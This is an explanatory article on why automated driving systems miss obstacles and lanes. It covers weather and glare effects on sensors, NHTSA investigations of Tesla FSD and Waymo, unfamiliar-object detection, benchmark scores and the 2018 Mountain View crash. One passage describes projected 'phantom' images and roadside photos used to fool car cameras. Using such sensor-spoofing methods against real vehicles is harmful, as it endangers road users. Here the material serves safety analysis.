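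Lidar pulses that strike a wet road at a shallow angle mostly reflect forward, away from the sensor, so the road surface returns few points and part of the scan may be blank. If a pulse reflects off the road, hits the back of a car and returns the same way, the lidar places a point as far below the road as the real one is above it. Software can delete points below the ground, but only if it can locate the ground, which is harder when the road has returned few points and the car is nearing the top of a hill. Camera images of a wet road also contain upside-down reflections of headlights and brake lights, which a detector may report as extra vehicles.

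### Low sun and dirty lenses

Each pixel in a camera has a maximum value, which is 255 in an ordinary digital image, and any brighter light also gives 255. If the sun is low and directly ahead, the sky around it and a white truck in front of it can both reach the maximum, leaving no trace of the truck's outline in the image for software to recover. SemanticSpray++ includes scenes in which sunlight, direct or reflected off the wet road, hides the vehicle ahead in this way.

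A shorter exposure keeps bright areas below the sensor's maximum but darkens the shadows, so a pedestrian under a bridge may disappear from the image. Many cameras therefore combine several exposures into one image. This helps a good deal, but some sunlight still scatters inside the lens and spreads a haze over the rest of the image.

Dirt on the lens makes the scattering worse. A speck is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch with less contrast. A raindrop acts as a small extra lens and distorts part of the scene.

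Dirt on a lidar's window weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If a film of road salt blocks 30% of the light in each direction, only 49% gets through. For an object larger than the beam, that reduces a range of 100 m to 70 m. A car at 65 mph needs 75 m to stop on a dry road, so the film alone makes that speed unsafe. Wipers and washers can clear the window, provided the software detects the loss of range.

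### Pictures taken for real things

A life-size photograph of cyclists on the back of a van gives a camera almost the same image as real cyclists. If the software estimates distance from the usual size of a cyclist, it may also put them in the wrong place, because a half-size picture on a van 20 m away takes up as many pixels as a real cyclist 40 m away. The car has to avoid the van anyway, but it may predict that the "cyclists" will turn or wobble, or it may wait behind a parked van for them to move off.

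Around 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested whether projected images, which they called phantoms, could fool cars. They projected figures and road signs onto roads and other surfaces near a Tesla and near a car fitted with a driver-assistance unit from Mobileye, a supplier of camera systems. The Tesla, which had a forward radar as well as cameras, slowed for a projected person even though the figure returned no radar echo. The Mobileye unit reported a projected sign as real. These systems are now several generations old, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often current cars would make the same mistake.

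The researchers proposed a check that uses only the camera image. Separate neural networks examine a detected object for four things:

- **Light:** whether it is as bright as a real object would be in that light.
- **Context:** whether it is somewhere such an object would normally be.
- **Surface:** whether the texture of the road or wall shows through it.
- **Depth:** whether it is flat.

A final network combines the results. This approach suits projections, which tend to be too bright and to have asphalt showing through them. The photograph on the van is harder to detect because it reflects daylight as a real object does, covers the paint completely, and shows cyclists, who belong on a road. Only its flatness distinguishes it from real cyclists, and flatness isn't conclusive because real road signs are flat too.

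A check that rejects false obstacles can also reject real ones. If it rejects a pedestrian because their reflective jacket is too bright, the car may not brake. The threshold for rejecting a detection of a person in the road has to be very strict.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

When a self-driving car detects no obstacle ahead, either the road is clear or the sensors can't detect what is on it. The system has to distinguish these two cases. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone, has software meant to detect when the cameras can't work properly and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this "degradation detection" when it began to drop radar in mid-2021.

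NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March, lists nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

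An alert one second before impact is little use, because a driver who takes 1.5 s to react will not have touched the brake.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said that its "direct photon counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles. In the document opening this stage, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original and the updated software, and lists six more incidents to examine.

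Nobody has published how far Teslas drive on FSD in fog or glare, so the nine crashes among millions of cars can't be turned into a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the agency believes they may be under-reported. The repeated pattern of late or missing warnings is stronger evidence than the number of crashes.

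On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and whether changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility had led to more misses.

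The letter lists 15 public statements for Tesla to justify or correct. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over in a whiteout.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or demanded a recall.

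### Staying off the road

A robotaxi company can avoid some of these problems by not driving in bad weather. When California's utilities regulator first let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, it excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. Waymo also suspended service during the storms of November 2026, though because of flooding. Companies also choose where to operate. Ikeda and colleagues observe that commercial robotaxis are concentrated in warm cities with clear weather, and that few run where rain, fog and snow are common.

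Keeping self-driving cars off the road in fog is sensible, but it affects what their safety record means. Suppose a fleet crashes once per million miles in clear weather and ten times per million miles in fog, and 2% of its miles are in fog. Its overall rate is 1.18 crashes per million miles. If the company stops driving in fog, the rate falls to 1, a 15% improvement with no change to the software. The roads may be safer as a result, unless the passengers switch to human drivers who crash just as often in fog. But the new rate doesn't measure how the cars would cope in fog, and it would be unfair to compare it with a rate for human drivers that includes foggy days.

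A company can't keep its cars out of bad weather completely. Fog can form within minutes, and a truck can throw up spray long after the rain has stopped. A car caught in such conditions has to detect that its sensors are impaired, slow down to suit their reduced range and find somewhere safe to stop. If it stops in its lane, it becomes an obstacle that the next driver might not see in time.

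## Why do cars miss chains, gates, debris and unfamiliar objects?

Even in clear weather with clean sensors, a car can miss an obstacle that is very small or thin, or unlike anything in the examples its software learned from. Small size matters most at highway speed, when the car has to react from far away. But Waymo robotaxis have also hit chains at 2 mph, when their sensors had plenty of time to detect them at close range, so small size doesn't explain those collisions.

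### Small objects far away

A lidar sends out its pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. For small angles,

gap = distance × angle

with the angle in radians. An angle of 0.1 degrees is 0.00175 radians, so two rows of pulses 0.1 degrees apart are about 17 cm apart at 100 m. A box 15 cm tall may sit between two rows at that distance and return nothing. At best, one row hits it. The lidar in the earlier examples had rows 0.2 degrees apart, so its gaps were twice as wide.

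Each camera pixel also covers a roughly fixed angle. In a camera 2,048 pixels wide with a 50-degree view, one pixel covers 4.3 cm at 100 m. The table shows how much of the box, and of a chain 2 cm thick, this camera and the 0.1-degree lidar would record.

| Distance | Gap between lidar rows | Pixels across the box | Pixels across the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 17 cm | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 75 m | 13 cm | 4.7 | 0.6 |
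| 50 m | 9 cm | 7 | 0.9 |
| 20 m | 3.5 cm | 18 | 2.3 |
| 5 m | 0.9 cm | 70 | 9 |

A car at 65 mph needs 75 m to stop on a dry road. At that distance, only one or two rows of lidar points hit a box on the road, and the camera shows it as a patch about five pixels square, which could just as well be a stain on the asphalt. At 25 mph the car needs only 14.5 m to stop, and at that distance about six rows hit the box.

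Low debris is even harder to detect. In about six scans out of ten, a metal bar 5 cm tall at 75 m falls between the rows of lidar pulses and is missed. When a pulse does hit the bar, the software has to work out that the point is above the road. This is difficult because the car pitches slightly when it brakes or crosses a bump, and an error of 0.05 degrees in the estimated pitch moves a point at 75 m up or down by 6.5 cm, more than the height of the bar.

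### Why a chain is harder to detect than a box

Unlike a box, a chain hides almost nothing behind it. At 20 m a lidar beam is about 4 cm wide, so a chain 2 cm thick blocks little more than half of it, and less where the beam passes through a link. The rest of the light continues and reflects off the road or a wall. The chain therefore returns only a weak echo that arrives before the one from the background, and some filters that remove snow from lidar data delete echoes of this kind.

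A gate arm is solid and thicker than a chain, but it lies parallel to the lidar's rows. At 50 m, only one or two rows hit an arm 10 cm thick. They produce a line of points about a metre above clear road, which looks nothing like a car or a pedestrian. Cameras have trouble with it too. Two cameras side by side measure distance by how far an object shifts sideways between their images, and a plain horizontal bar looks the same when it shifts sideways. They can measure the distance only at the arm's ends or painted stripes.

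These difficulties shrink as the car approaches. At 8 mph a car can stop in less than 3 m, and 5 m away the lidar rows are close enough together that two of them hit even a 2 cm chain. If a car hits a chain at that speed, it is more likely that the software failed to recognise the chain as an object, or detected it and responded wrongly.

### Objects outside the training data

Engineers call an object "out-of-distribution" if the data a model learned from contains few or no examples of its kind. A typical detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and a limited number of other categories. Training penalizes the detector for reporting anything without a box, so an unlabelled ladder on the road in one of those images pushes it to treat ladders as background.

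Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, note that detectors tend to ignore unfamiliar objects or put them in a familiar category with too much confidence. In their example, the software classifies a heavy metal object as rubbish, so the car drives on.

The overconfidence comes partly from the way these networks calculate probabilities. A network gives each category k a raw score z_k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

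p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, even when every category fits badly. Suppose an image patch shows a mattress, and the network gives it −4 for road, −7 for vehicle and −8 for pedestrian, all poor scores. Softmax still gives road a probability of 94%, because road is the least bad fit.

Developers can add a category for everything else, like "other" in Uber's software, but a network learns a category from examples, and no set of examples covers everything that can fall off a truck.

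### Scoring every pixel for strangeness

Software can instead keep the familiar categories and look for parts of the image that fit none of them. A segmentation network, which assigns a category to every pixel, calculates the raw scores, and the software turns these into a strangeness score for each pixel. The simplest strangeness score is 1 minus the highest probability, but this is only 0.06 for the mattress, too low to mark it as strange. The highest raw score works better here, because it might be 10 for an ordinary patch of road but is only −4 for the mattress.

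Next, the software discards everything outside the road, keeps the pixels whose strangeness exceeds a threshold, and groups neighbouring ones into patches. Lidar or a pair of cameras measures the distance to each patch. The planner can then avoid the patch without the software having to identify it.

Pixels showing something harmless, such as a fresh asphalt repair or an unusual manhole cover, may also fit the road category badly.

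### What the test scores mean

Researchers compare such methods on recordings in which people have marked every obstacle pixel. They measure precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to real obstacles, and recall, the share of real obstacle pixels that the software flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number. The software ranks all pixels from strangest to most ordinary, and researchers go down the list, calculate the precision at each obstacle pixel, and average the results. If an image had only two obstacle pixels and the software ranked them first and fourth, precision would be 100% at the first and 50% at the second, for an average precision of 75%. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of obstacle pixels in the data.

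The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of harmless pixels that the software flags as obstacles when its threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

Two older test sets are Lost and Found, the 2016 collection of small road hazards, and SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 collection of still images with unfamiliar objects in road scenes. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) adapted Lost and Found and three other collections to test methods on sequences of frames, because cars record video. The largest of these has 12,480 frames from China, with traffic cones, poles, dustbins and tricycles on the road. The networks they tested had trained on ordinary street scenes without such obstacles.

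The table gives some of their results as average precision, followed by the false positive rate at 95% recall.

| Method | Lost and Found | Chinese recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.7%, 95% | 0.02%, 95% |
| Highest probability (single images) | 7%, 56% | Not tested |
| Highest raw score (single images) | 10%, 36% | Not tested |
| RbA (single images) | 43%, 94% | Not tested |
| M2F-Video (video) | 61%, 27% | 0.5%, 30% |
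| CC-SAM2 (video) | 58%, 6% | 2.1%, 4% |

RbA shows why one measure isn't enough. It ranks many obstacle pixels near the top, so its average precision is respectable, but it ranks others so low that it must flag nearly the whole road to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

CC-SAM2, the researchers' own method, has by far the lowest false positive rate in both columns, but at that setting it would still be useless for triggering the brakes. Suppose a frame from Lost and Found has a million road pixels, about 7,300 of which belong to obstacles. The software flags 6,900 of those and 62,000 harmless ones, so nine out of ten flagged pixels are false alarms. In the Chinese recordings, where obstacle pixels are much rarer, only about one flagged pixel in 200 belongs to an obstacle.

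Rarity also accounts for most of the fall in CC-SAM2's average precision from 58% to 2.1%. The method does about 80 times better than random guessing on Lost and Found and roughly 100 times better on the Chinese recordings. Obstacles are even rarer on an ordinary drive, where most frames contain none.

A developer would therefore set a stricter threshold and accept more misses, but the car could still brake needlessly too often. Suppose the stricter software wrongly flags a patch in only one frame out of 1,000. At ten frames a second, that is 36 false patches an hour, or more than one a mile at 30 mph. If the car braked for each of them, the software could produce no more than one false patch in 1.2 million frames to keep needless braking to once per 1,000 miles. Neither of the two measures shows whether a method is close to that rate.

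### What video adds

CC-SAM2 builds on Segment Anything 2, a large network trained to outline objects in video. Rai and colleagues left that network unchanged and trained only a new final stage, which scores each pixel against the familiar street categories. The network keeps a memory of earlier frames, so a real object it has outlined once should be easier to find again.

Video helped most in the long Chinese recordings. In the shorter recordings, single-image methods often did better on measures that count whole patches. Measured this way, the best precision was 53% on Lost and Found, but no method reached 1% on the Chinese recordings.

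Giving CC-SAM2 more frames at once could make it worse. On another set of German recordings, its average precision fell from 65% with two frames to 17% with eight. The researchers suggest that the frames were too far apart, at about three a second. A car at 30 mph moves 4.5 m between frames, so its view of a nearby obstacle changes a good deal.

Every method produced many false alarms on recordings from India, and even more at night. Because the networks were trained on German streets, much of an ordinary Indian road was unfamiliar to them, along with the obstacles.

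Rai and colleagues also left obstacles smaller than 225 pixels, or a square 15 pixels on a side, out of Lost and Found. In the example camera, a 15 cm box doesn't reach that size until it is about 23 m away, and a car can stop in that distance only if it is going about 33 mph or slower. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that software can find a small box in time on a highway.

### Mapping occupied space

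A car can also look for obstacles without classifying them. An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates how likely each cell is to contain something. If a lidar pulse reflects off a surface 20 m away, the cell at 20 m is probably occupied and the cells between the car and that surface are probably empty.

The software combines many pulses by multiplying odds. Suppose a cell starts with even odds of being occupied. Each reflection from inside the cell multiplies those odds by 2.3, and each pulse that passes through multiplies them by 0.67. Three reflections bring the odds to about 12 to 1, or 92%. A mattress would reflect pulses from many cells, so the software would rate them as probably occupied whether or not the training data contained a mattress.

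A chain is still hard to detect. If the cells are 20 cm across, a 2 cm chain takes up a tenth of a cell's height, and perhaps one pulse in ten hits it. After one reflection and nine pulses that pass through, the estimated chance that the cell is occupied is only 6%. Cells 2 cm across would separate the chain from the air around it, but a space 100 m long, 20 m wide and 3 m high would then need 750 million cells instead of 750,000. The designer could instead let one reflection outweigh many passing pulses, but then the car could mistake a raindrop for an obstacle.

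Neural networks can also estimate occupancy from camera images. With any sensor, an occupied cell might hold concrete or a paper bag, so the car still has to judge how harmful a collision would be.

Taha and colleagues tried to build part of that judgement into the detector. They trained it to label each object harmful or harmless by its position, with no other category. An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies in a zone ahead of the car, which turns with the steering and has a length of

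length = 2 s × speed + a minimum safe distance

The rule is useful mainly because the detector learns to look for anything in the way. But at 65 mph, the first term in the zone's length is 58 m and the car needs 75 m to stop, so the zone is too short unless the minimum distance is at least 17 m. The rule also marks an empty bag in the lane as harmful. The researchers present it as a simplified first step, and they trained and tested the detector on data from a driving simulator.

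### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model learns from a huge range of captioned images, so it can name a ladder or a mattress even if no driving dataset includes one. A car could send it a picture and ask whether anything in the lane would be dangerous to hit. A good answer would distinguish a dangerous metal ramp from a harmless flattened box, which a strangeness score can't do because both objects are strange.

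Such models are too slow to trigger emergency braking. Shrinking the image speeds them up but can erase the obstacle. If the image is reduced from 2,048 pixels wide to 512, the box at 100 m covers less than one pixel. The models are more useful to a car that has already stopped in front of something odd. Developers can also run them on recorded drives to find unusual objects, which they can then label and use to train a faster detector.

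### Waymo's chains and gates

On 13 May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24016, into Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency had 22 reports, which included 17 collisions and no injuries. *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the document that opened the investigation, describes cars that hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and others that drove into construction zones or towards oncoming traffic.

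A month later, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several collisions were with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Some had happened near pedestrians. The agency also asked how Waymo copes when somebody moves a gate or sign in an area it has already mapped. For example, a map made during the day may show an open driveway where a chain hangs at night.

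When NHTSA closed the case on 25 July 2025, it had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* on CarComplaints. NHTSA had asked Waymo for every similar incident since July 2021, defined broadly enough to include traffic violations and needless responses to signs, so the rise from 22 reports doesn't mean that the cars had become 17 times worse. The agency took no further action, citing its analysis of the data and two Waymo recalls, as Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports. One was the recall over the utility pole, and the other concerned chains and gates.

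Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA had cited seven of these, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. It doesn't say how many collisions fall into each group, and it lists the underlying cause as "not reported".

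The software might detect an obstacle but respond to it wrongly. For example, it might give a chain a low damage score, as it did with the utility pole, or predict that a gate will open before the car arrives. Better sensors would not correct either mistake.

Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on software updates when the investigation began. It released the final update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December. It filed the recall in May 2025 to meet its reporting obligations, and said the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

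Collisions with chains continued in 2025. In September, a Waymo car hit a hanging chain in an Austin car park at 8 mph, according to the company's report to NHTSA, which is reproduced in *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) on Platform Aeronaut, a site that tracks robotaxis. Other reports on the site describe five more chain collisions between April and June 2025, in Tempe, Phoenix and Los Angeles, at 2 to 7 mph. Three of the six happened between midnight and 3:15 a.m., when many businesses close off their car parks.

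Six collisions in six months is a faster pace than 16 in two years, but Waymo's cars were driving many more miles, so the update may well have lowered the rate per mile. The count for 2025 may also be incomplete. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds on 16 June 2025, so companies no longer have to report many minor bumps.

A self-driving car has to time its passage through a gate as well as detect the gate. In June 2026 a Waymo car in Scottsdale slowed behind an SUV waiting at closed barrier arms. According to the report on Platform Aeronaut, the arms lifted, the SUV drove on, and the Waymo car then collided with the arms at 2 mph. Many car park barriers let one vehicle through at a time, so software that treats a raised arm as an open road may send the car under the arm as it comes down.

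An obstacle can also be above the car's body. In February 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles drove slowly out from under a covered driveway, and its roof sensor hit a clearance bar.

In rare cases, hitting a gate is the right choice. In November 2026, a Waymo car stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego and the crossing gates came down. It reversed through a gate arm to clear the tracks, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The car should not have stopped there, but once it had, hitting the gate was much better than colliding with a train.

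### The gate arm and Tesla's Summon

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets an owner call a car across a car park with a phone app. It is a driver-assistance system, and the owner is supposed to watch and stop the car if necessary. NHTSA investigated the feature from January 2025 to 3 April 2026, covering about 2.6 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents out of millions of sessions, including 97 crashes and no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, parked vehicles and short bollards, usually soon after they began to move. In one incident, a car did not yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the person using the app did not stop the car.

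Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. Four dealt with blocked cameras, after two cars with snow on their cameras hit parked vehicles. On 6 February 2025 Tesla added a more detailed occupancy network to improve the response to moving gates, and on 20 November it added detections from a separate neural network. It makes sense to use both, because an occupancy network can register a gate arm without recognising it, and a detector can recognise an arm too thin to fill one of the occupancy network's cells.

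NHTSA does not say how many gate collisions happened before and after each update, so it isn't clear how well the updates worked. The agency closed the case because incidents were rare and minor.

### Debris strikes

Sensor resolution matters most for debris. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In 106 of them, a driverless passenger vehicle drove forward into something other than moving traffic. About 17% of these involved debris, 12% chains, cables or ropes, and 10% gate arms. In one crash, which may have involved another kind of automated vehicle, debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the vehicle drove on.

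Waymo's cars have continued to hit debris since then. These are some of the cases that the company reported, as reproduced by Platform Aeronaut.

| Place and date | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, December 2025 | 25 mph | A front tyre hit debris at an intersection |
| San Mateo, April 2026 | 63 mph | Debris flew over the median into the lane, and the car had begun to slow |
| Los Angeles, April 2026 | 19 mph | Debris deflated a tyre |
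| Phoenix, May 2026 | 20 mph | The car began to steer left, but its right side hit the debris |
| Mesa, May 2026 | 45 mph | A front tyre hit debris |
| Los Angeles, June 2026 | 34 mph | A metal pipe came in from the opposite side of the road |

A human driver would probably have hit the debris in San Mateo too. At 63 mph a car needs about 71 m to stop, and the debris may have landed closer than that. The Mesa crash is more worrying because Waymo's report, on Platform Aeronaut, mentions no braking or steering, and the car needed a tow. At 45 mph the car needed 39 m to stop. At that distance, a lidar with rows 0.1 degrees apart would hit a box 15 cm tall with two rows. But the report doesn't give the size of the debris, and several of these cars hit debris with a tyre, which suggests that it was low.

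Hitting debris can lead to a second crash. In Mountain View in April 2026, a Waymo car's tyre hit debris, and the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The report on Platform Aeronaut lists a passenger car in the collision and gives the Waymo car's speed as 0 mph.

These reports don't show how often the cars avoid debris, because companies report only collisions. Studies that compare robotaxis with human drivers may leave out even those collisions. Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 of 977 incidents that they did not consider real crashes, such as running over small debris or being struck by a parking gate arm. They excluded another 88 because they happened off public roads, where most of the chains hang. These exclusions are fair in a comparison with human drivers, who rarely report such bumps to the police, but they make a good result almost no evidence of how well the cars avoid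 chains or debris.

In 2025, two men set out to cross the United States in a Tesla on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) without taking over from the software. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a metal ramp on the highway at roughly 75 mph without braking or swerving, InsideEVs reports, and the impact broke part of the suspension. The ramp was in clear view for eight seconds, according to Carscoops. A car at that speed covers about 270 m in eight seconds and needs only 97 m to stop on a dry road.

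The software may have missed the ramp, or it may have detected it and classified it as safe to drive over. The men misjudged the object themselves. According to Futurism's *Bumpy Road*, the passenger first said it looked like roadkill, and the driver, who was responsible for avoiding it, did not take over until after the impact. Jalopnik reports that in a test by the car-review company Edmunds, a 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris, so the tester had to steer around it.

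Another Tesla owner later drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without intervening, according to Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026). The drive is good evidence that the software can handle ordinary highways and junctions for days at a time, but only weak evidence that it can avoid debris. The AAA Foundation's estimate of 50,700 debris-related crashes a year works out at about one for every 60 million miles Americans drove. Minor strikes are more common, but a driver could easily cover 2,700 miles without meeting dangerous debris.

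## How does a car find its lane when there are no markings?

An object is an obstacle only if it lies in the path the car means to take. A car that misjudges its lane may brake for a harmless post beside the road, or steer at a barrier that it should have passed. On a bend the lane isn't even straight ahead. At a distance x, a bend of radius R shifts the lane sideways by about

x² / (2R)

A car travelling at 65 mph needs 75 m to stop on a dry road. Over that distance, a bend with a radius of 500 m shifts the lane 5.6 m to one side, or about one and a half lane widths. A truck parked straight ahead may therefore be outside the car's path, while one off to the side may be blocking it. If the software overestimates the radius by 10%, it misplaces the lane by half a metre at that distance.

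A car can look for painted lines, infer the lane from its surroundings, read it from a stored map, or use a neural network to predict the whole road layout. Many systems combine several of these methods.

### Following the paint

The software first picks out the paint in the camera image. In one common approach, a neural network labels each pixel as lane line or background, and a further step groups the labelled pixels into separate lines. The software then uses the camera's height and angle to convert the pixels into positions on the road, and fits a curve to each line, such as

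y = a + b·x + c·x²

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. Here a is how far the line is from the car, b depends on the angle between the car and the line, and c on how sharply the road bends. The car's lane is the space between the nearest line on its left and the nearest on its right, and the planner usually aims for the middle.

*GFSR* (2026) presents a new lane detector and reviews other approaches. Some networks directly output the numbers that define each line's curve, and others find a few key points on each line and join them. The new detector starts with 192 candidate lines and adjusts the points along each one until it fits the image. A method that looks for whole lines handles gaps in the paint better because it is built on the assumption that a lane line is long, thin and continuous.

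When the paint is worn, the software has a shorter stretch of line to fit a curve to. Suppose the paint is visible for only 30 m, and a small error in c puts the curve 10 cm off at that distance. The error grows with the square of the distance, so at 75 m the curve is more than 60 cm off.

Extra lines can cause as much trouble as missing ones. When road crews move a lane, the old paint, or the mark left by grinding it off, may stand out as clearly as the new line. Tar used to seal cracks can look brighter than paint under a low sun. The software may follow the wrong line, or fit one curve through parts of the right line and the wrong one.

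### Scores on roads without lines

Researchers often test lane detectors on CULane, a collection of 133,235 images from more than 55 hours of driving. About 12% of its test images are in the "no line" category and 28% are in "normal", according to *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026). People have marked where the lanes run even when there is no paint, judging from the rest of the scene.

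To score a detector, researchers draw each predicted line and each correct line as a strip 30 pixels wide. A prediction counts as correct if the area the two strips share is more than half the area they cover together. For two upright strips, this allows an error of about 10 pixels. If the camera's view is 50 degrees wide, 10 pixels span about 6 cm at 10 m away but more than 40 cm at 75 m.

The F1 score combines precision, P, and recall, R, here counted in whole lines instead of pixels:

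F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If there are 100 real lines and a detector predicts 90, of which 54 are correct, its precision is 60%, its recall is 54% and its F1 score is 57%. That F1 score is about the best of any detector in the table on roads without lines. The table's figures come from GFSR and *DiffusionLane* (Zhou and Shao, 2025).

| Detector | Normal | Night | Glare | No line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
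| SCNN (2018) | 90.6% | 66.1% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| DiffusionLane (2025) | 94.2% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 56.5% |
| DLNet | 94.1% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 56.8% |
| GFSR (2026) | 94.3% | 76.6% | 76.0% | 55.4% |

Lane detectors' scores on unmarked roads have risen by 13 points since 2018, but recent progress has been slow. The detector GFSR scores higher than an earlier one, CLRerNet, on the test as a whole but slightly lower on the "no line" images.

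The F1 score of 57% comes from single images, so it doesn't mean that a car would leave its lane 43% of the time. A moving car can remember the lines it passed a second ago and may have a map. Some of the "errors" are also disagreements with a person's guess about where an invisible line should be. But the test's tolerance is generous. Requiring the strips to overlap by 75% lowered GFSR's overall score from 81% to 65%.

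Lane detectors also do worse on roads unlike the ones they trained on. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) reports that CLRerNet scored 96% accuracy when trained and tested on TuSimple, a collection of highway images, but only 65% on the researchers' own recordings without retraining. Their new detector scored 83% in the same test, but it processes only 1.6 images a second, and a car at 65 mph travels 18 m between images.

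Misleading patterns cause a smaller drop. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, used a driving simulator to add shadows, reflections, tyre marks and other patterns that can resemble lane lines. F1 scores fell by an average of 10.5%, and shadows reduced accuracy the most. In simulation, these patterns could also cause OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to make wrong driving decisions. The researchers designed the scenes to be difficult, so the results don't show how often such patterns would mislead a car on a real road.

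### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot drove into the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

The Tesla was travelling south on US-101, in the lane next to a left-hand exit. A triangle of pavement called a gore, which drivers are not meant to enter, separated the lane from the exit. It was 192 m long and widened to 5.3 m at the barrier, with a white line down each side and no stripes in between. The left line was clear, but the right line, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded along its first half.

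| Seconds before impact | Distance left | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Over 171 m | Followed another car at about 65 mph |
| 5.9 | 171 m | Steered left, towards the gore |
| 3.9 | 114 m | Fully inside the gore, lost track of the car ahead and began to speed up from 62 mph |
| 0 | 0 m | Hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph |

The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost its prediction of the lane briefly, or had found a stronger line on the left side of the gore. With a white line on either side, the gore would have looked much like a lane. Assuming it widened steadily, it reached the width of an ordinary lane about 60 m before the barrier. The sun was also shining towards the camera, but investigators judged that a person could still see the lines easily.

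Autopilot sped up because the driver had set a cruising speed of 75 mph and it no longer detected a car in front. The automatic emergency braking did nothing, because Tesla had designed it to detect vehicles, not the end of a barrier. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second's delay needs 69 m to stop, and this car had 114 m. Even a driver who took 1.5 s to react could have stopped in about 96 m. The driver neither braked nor steered, and the NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

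Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The NTSB found that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

The car recorded two similar swerves in the previous month, apparently near the same gore. Both times the driver steered back within two seconds. A worn line looks much the same every morning, so software that misreads it once is likely to misread it again. A driver who has corrected the mistake before may expect to catch it next time.

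### Driver assistance since 2018

Tesla changed its lane software after the crash. From June 2018, if the car detected unusual lane lines, or found neither a valid lane nor a vehicle to follow, it immediately warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. In the conditions of the crash, the older software would have given its first warning only after three minutes. Tesla also added a collision warning and avoidance system based on "drivable space". The NTSB could not say whether the changes to the lane software would have prevented the crash.

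Newer software, such as the occupancy network that Tesla later added to Summon, is more likely to detect a barrier. US rules still don't require cars to brake for one. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to test collision avoidance against roadside hardware, but the braking standard due in 2029 doesn't include such tests.

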